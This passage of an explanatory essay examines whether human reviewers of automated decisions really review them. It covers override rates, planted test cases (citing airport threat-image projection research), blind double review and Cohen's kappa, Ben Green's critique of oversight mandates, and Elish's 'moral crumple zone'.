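| Information | The relevant facts, including some the software doesn't have | Dutch officials saw a family's high risk score but not the reasons for it |
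| Competence | Training in how the system works and where it fails | HMRC's temporary staff could not do the payroll check |
| Time | Few enough cases to read each one | Cigna's records showed an average of 1.2 seconds per denial |
| Authority | Freedom to change the result without being punished | naviHealth's staff risked discipline for missing the predicted length of stay |
| Use of that authority | Real consideration of each case | The ICO's manager only glanced at "red" candidates |

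An organization can check the first four conditions by looking at its staffing, training and rules, but the last requires evidence of what reviewers do. In 2019 the ICO warned that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the software and cannot show that they assessed the cases, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019). The second part of that warning is essential because reviewers who assess cases properly will also usually agree with software that is accurate.

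### Why a 1 percent override rate can mean two things

The override rate is the share of the software's recommendations that reviewers reject. If *e* is the share of recommendations that are wrong, *h* the share of wrong ones that the reviewer rejects, and *w* the share of correct ones that the reviewer rejects, then

override rate = e × h + (1 − e) × w

Very different values can produce the same result. The table compares two invented companies, each with 10,000 recommendations.

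| | Excellent software, careful reviewer | Poor software, rubber stamp |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 100 | 2,000 |
| Wrong ones the reviewer rejects | 95 | 100 |
| Correct ones the reviewer rejects | 5 | 0 |
| Override rate | 1% | 1% |
| Wrong decisions after review | 10 | 1,900 |

A manager who sees only the override rate cannot tell these companies apart. A minimum rate would not help. If the first company required its reviewer to reject 5 percent of recommendations, she would have to reject another 400. Only five errors are left, so at least 395 of those rejections would be mistakes.

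Both companies could test their reviewers by planting cases with known answers, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands in Claude Code. If each company adds 100 wrong recommendations to the queue without identifying them, the careful reviewer will reject about 95 and the rubber-stamping one about 5. Ten planted errors would probably be enough, since the rubber-stamping reviewer has less than one chance in 10,000 of catching five or more. Companies also need to plant some correct recommendations, or a reviewer could get a perfect score by rejecting everything.

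### Time, agreement and appeals

Time per case is easy to record and can expose the worst reviews, since nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds. A longer time is weaker evidence of real review, because a reviewer may leave a case open while doing something else. Averages can also mislead. If an analyst closes 900 alerts in five seconds each and spends half an hour on each of another 100, the average is about three minutes, which is not close to the time spent on any alert. Comparing times by outcome is more informative. The ICO's manager would probably spend minutes on each "green" candidate and seconds on each "red" one.

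Another method is to have two people judge the same case independently, without seeing the software's recommendation or each other's answer. Their agreement shows whether the decision depends on who gets the file. But if both people give the same answer to almost every case, they will agree often even if neither reads anything. If two analysts each close 96 percent of alerts at random, they will agree on about 92 percent of them. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that corrects for chance agreement, is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. If the analysts agree on 94 percent of alerts, kappa is only about 0.22.

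Blind review can measure how strongly the software influences reviewers. Suppose reviewers who see its recommendations reject 1 percent of them, while reviewers who judge the same cases blind disagree with the software in 15 percent. Seeing the recommendations then accounts for the difference of 14 percentage points. Someone still has to investigate the cases where they disagreed to find out whether the software was correcting the reviewers or misleading them, because high agreement does not show that the answers are right.

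The reversal rate on appeal covers only the decisions that people contest, and nobody contests a money-laundering alert that a bank wrongly closed. The rate also depends on who hears the appeal. Cigna's own doctor upheld van Terheyden's denial, for example, but an outside doctor overturned it. A low reversal rate may mean that the first reviewers were careful or that the appeal reviewers were careless.

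### Planted cases at the airport

Airports have the longest experience with planted cases. Their software inserts images of guns, knives and bombs into X-rays of passengers' bags and records whether the screener notices. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues studied almost 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. The software put a false threat in 2.9 percent of bags. A screener who spotted one learned at once that it was a test and checked the bag again without the false image.

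Buser and colleagues asked how many tests it takes to measure a screener's skill. They used reliability, the share of the variation in people's scores that comes from skill and not luck. About 100 tests per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first impression or for comparing groups. For decisions with consequences for the screener, such as compulsory retraining, they recommend at least 0.8. On average that took 214 tests in half a year, and 0.9 took 481.

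The longer a test, the more reliable it is, according to the Spearman–Brown formula:

r₂ = k × r₁ / (1 + (k − 1) × r₁)

Here r₁ is the reliability of the original test, and r₂ is the reliability of one *k* times as long. Raising reliability from 0.7 to 0.9 takes almost four times as many tests, and the airport's results closely matched the formula.

If a bank planted alerts at the airport's rate, an analyst who reads 390 alerts a month would get about 11 tests, which would take almost four hours. The bank's 259 analysts would together complete more than 2,900 tests in a month, plenty to show whether the team is really reviewing its alerts. But if bank alerts were like the airport's images, measuring one analyst's performance with a reliability of 0.8 would take about a year and a half.

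Buser and colleagues compared screeners' scores on the projected images with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle prohibited items through security. Screeners with better scores were more likely to find the smuggled items, and an increase of one standard deviation in their score raised the odds by nearly half. However, the scores overstated how well screeners detected real items. Screeners found 79 percent of the smuggled items but a larger share of the projected images, and an earlier study found that about a third of the images looked unrealistic. Scores also rose over the four years, perhaps because screeners improved or because they began to recognize the images.

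A bank would face the same problems, and it could base planted alerts only on crimes it already understands, so a high score would not show that its analysts could recognize a new method of money laundering. Because people catch a larger share of bad cases when such cases are common, the analysts might also do worse if the bank stopped planting alerts.

An analyst may also catch a planted error and recommend a different decision, only for a supervisor to restore the original. A test of reviewers' authority therefore has to follow the case to the final decision. Airports' covert tests come closer to this because they cover the whole checkpoint, including bag searches and pat-downs.

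### Should the law require a person at all?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green examines 41 such policies and argues that they assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, when the evidence suggests they mostly cannot. In his view, requiring human review then makes a flawed system look acceptable without fixing it, and lets the agency and its software supplier blame the reviewer when something goes wrong.

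Green proposes that institutions carry the burden of proof. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision and present evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public could then examine that case, and the agency could use the system only after a democratic body approved it.

Much of the evidence from exception queues, such as the denials that Cigna's doctors signed in batches, supports his criticism. His proposal is also practical, because Grimon and Mills's trial of a child-protection score suggests that some programs could pass his test. But an agency should have to repeat the test whenever the staff, the workload or the software changes. HMRC, for example, ran a pilot with experienced staff and then expanded the scheme without them.

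Defenders of human review can answer that people are needed to handle unusual circumstances as well as to catch errors. The Dutch regulator gives the example of software that treats a very large amount as a sign of fraud when someone has misplaced a comma. In another example, an algorithm rates a warehouse worker as a poor performer for clocking in late on the day of a dental appointment. People easily spot such mistakes, and they can call and ask. This argument is weaker than it was, because AI agents can now read a file and notice a typing error too.

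Accountability is harder to automate. Someone has to be able to explain a decision to a court and face consequences for a bad one, and software can do neither. People who lose their income should also be able to make their case to someone who can change the result, even if that person is no more accurate than the software. The GDPR protects this by giving people a right to human intervention after some automated decisions, which does not require a person to approve every case beforehand.

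These arguments are compatible with Green's if organizations stop using one reviewer to satisfy both. The ICO lets employers either make sure that a person properly considers every candidate or admit that the decision is automated and provide the safeguards. A company whose reviewers fail to catch planted errors should take the second option, tell people that software made the decision and pay for a good appeals service. It would still need to reread a random sample of unchallenged decisions.

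### Blame without control

Accountability is a good reason for keeping a person only if that person had some control. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish's study of several well-known accidents involving automated systems and the press coverage of them, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where the person nearest to a failure takes the blame despite having little or no control over it. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. The person who takes the blame similarly protects the technology and the organization behind it.

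Exception queues make it easy to blame the reviewer because each case carries a reviewer's name. An analyst who closes 100 alerts a day under pressure from a backlog may be the only person on record when one of those alerts turns out to involve a drug cartel. The record is less likely to show who set the threshold, refused to hire more staff or bought the software. At U.S. Bank, however, FinCEN looked beyond the analysts and fined a senior executive.

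Planted cases could make this problem worse if managers use them to find people to blame. Some airports already reward or penalize screeners according to their scores. An analyst who catches 80 of 100 planted cases could have a true detection rate of about 71 to 87 percent, so managers who enforce a strict pass mark of 80 would punish some analysts for bad luck. If nearly everyone on a team scores badly, the queue is a more likely cause than the analysts, and the manager who controls the workload should answer for it.
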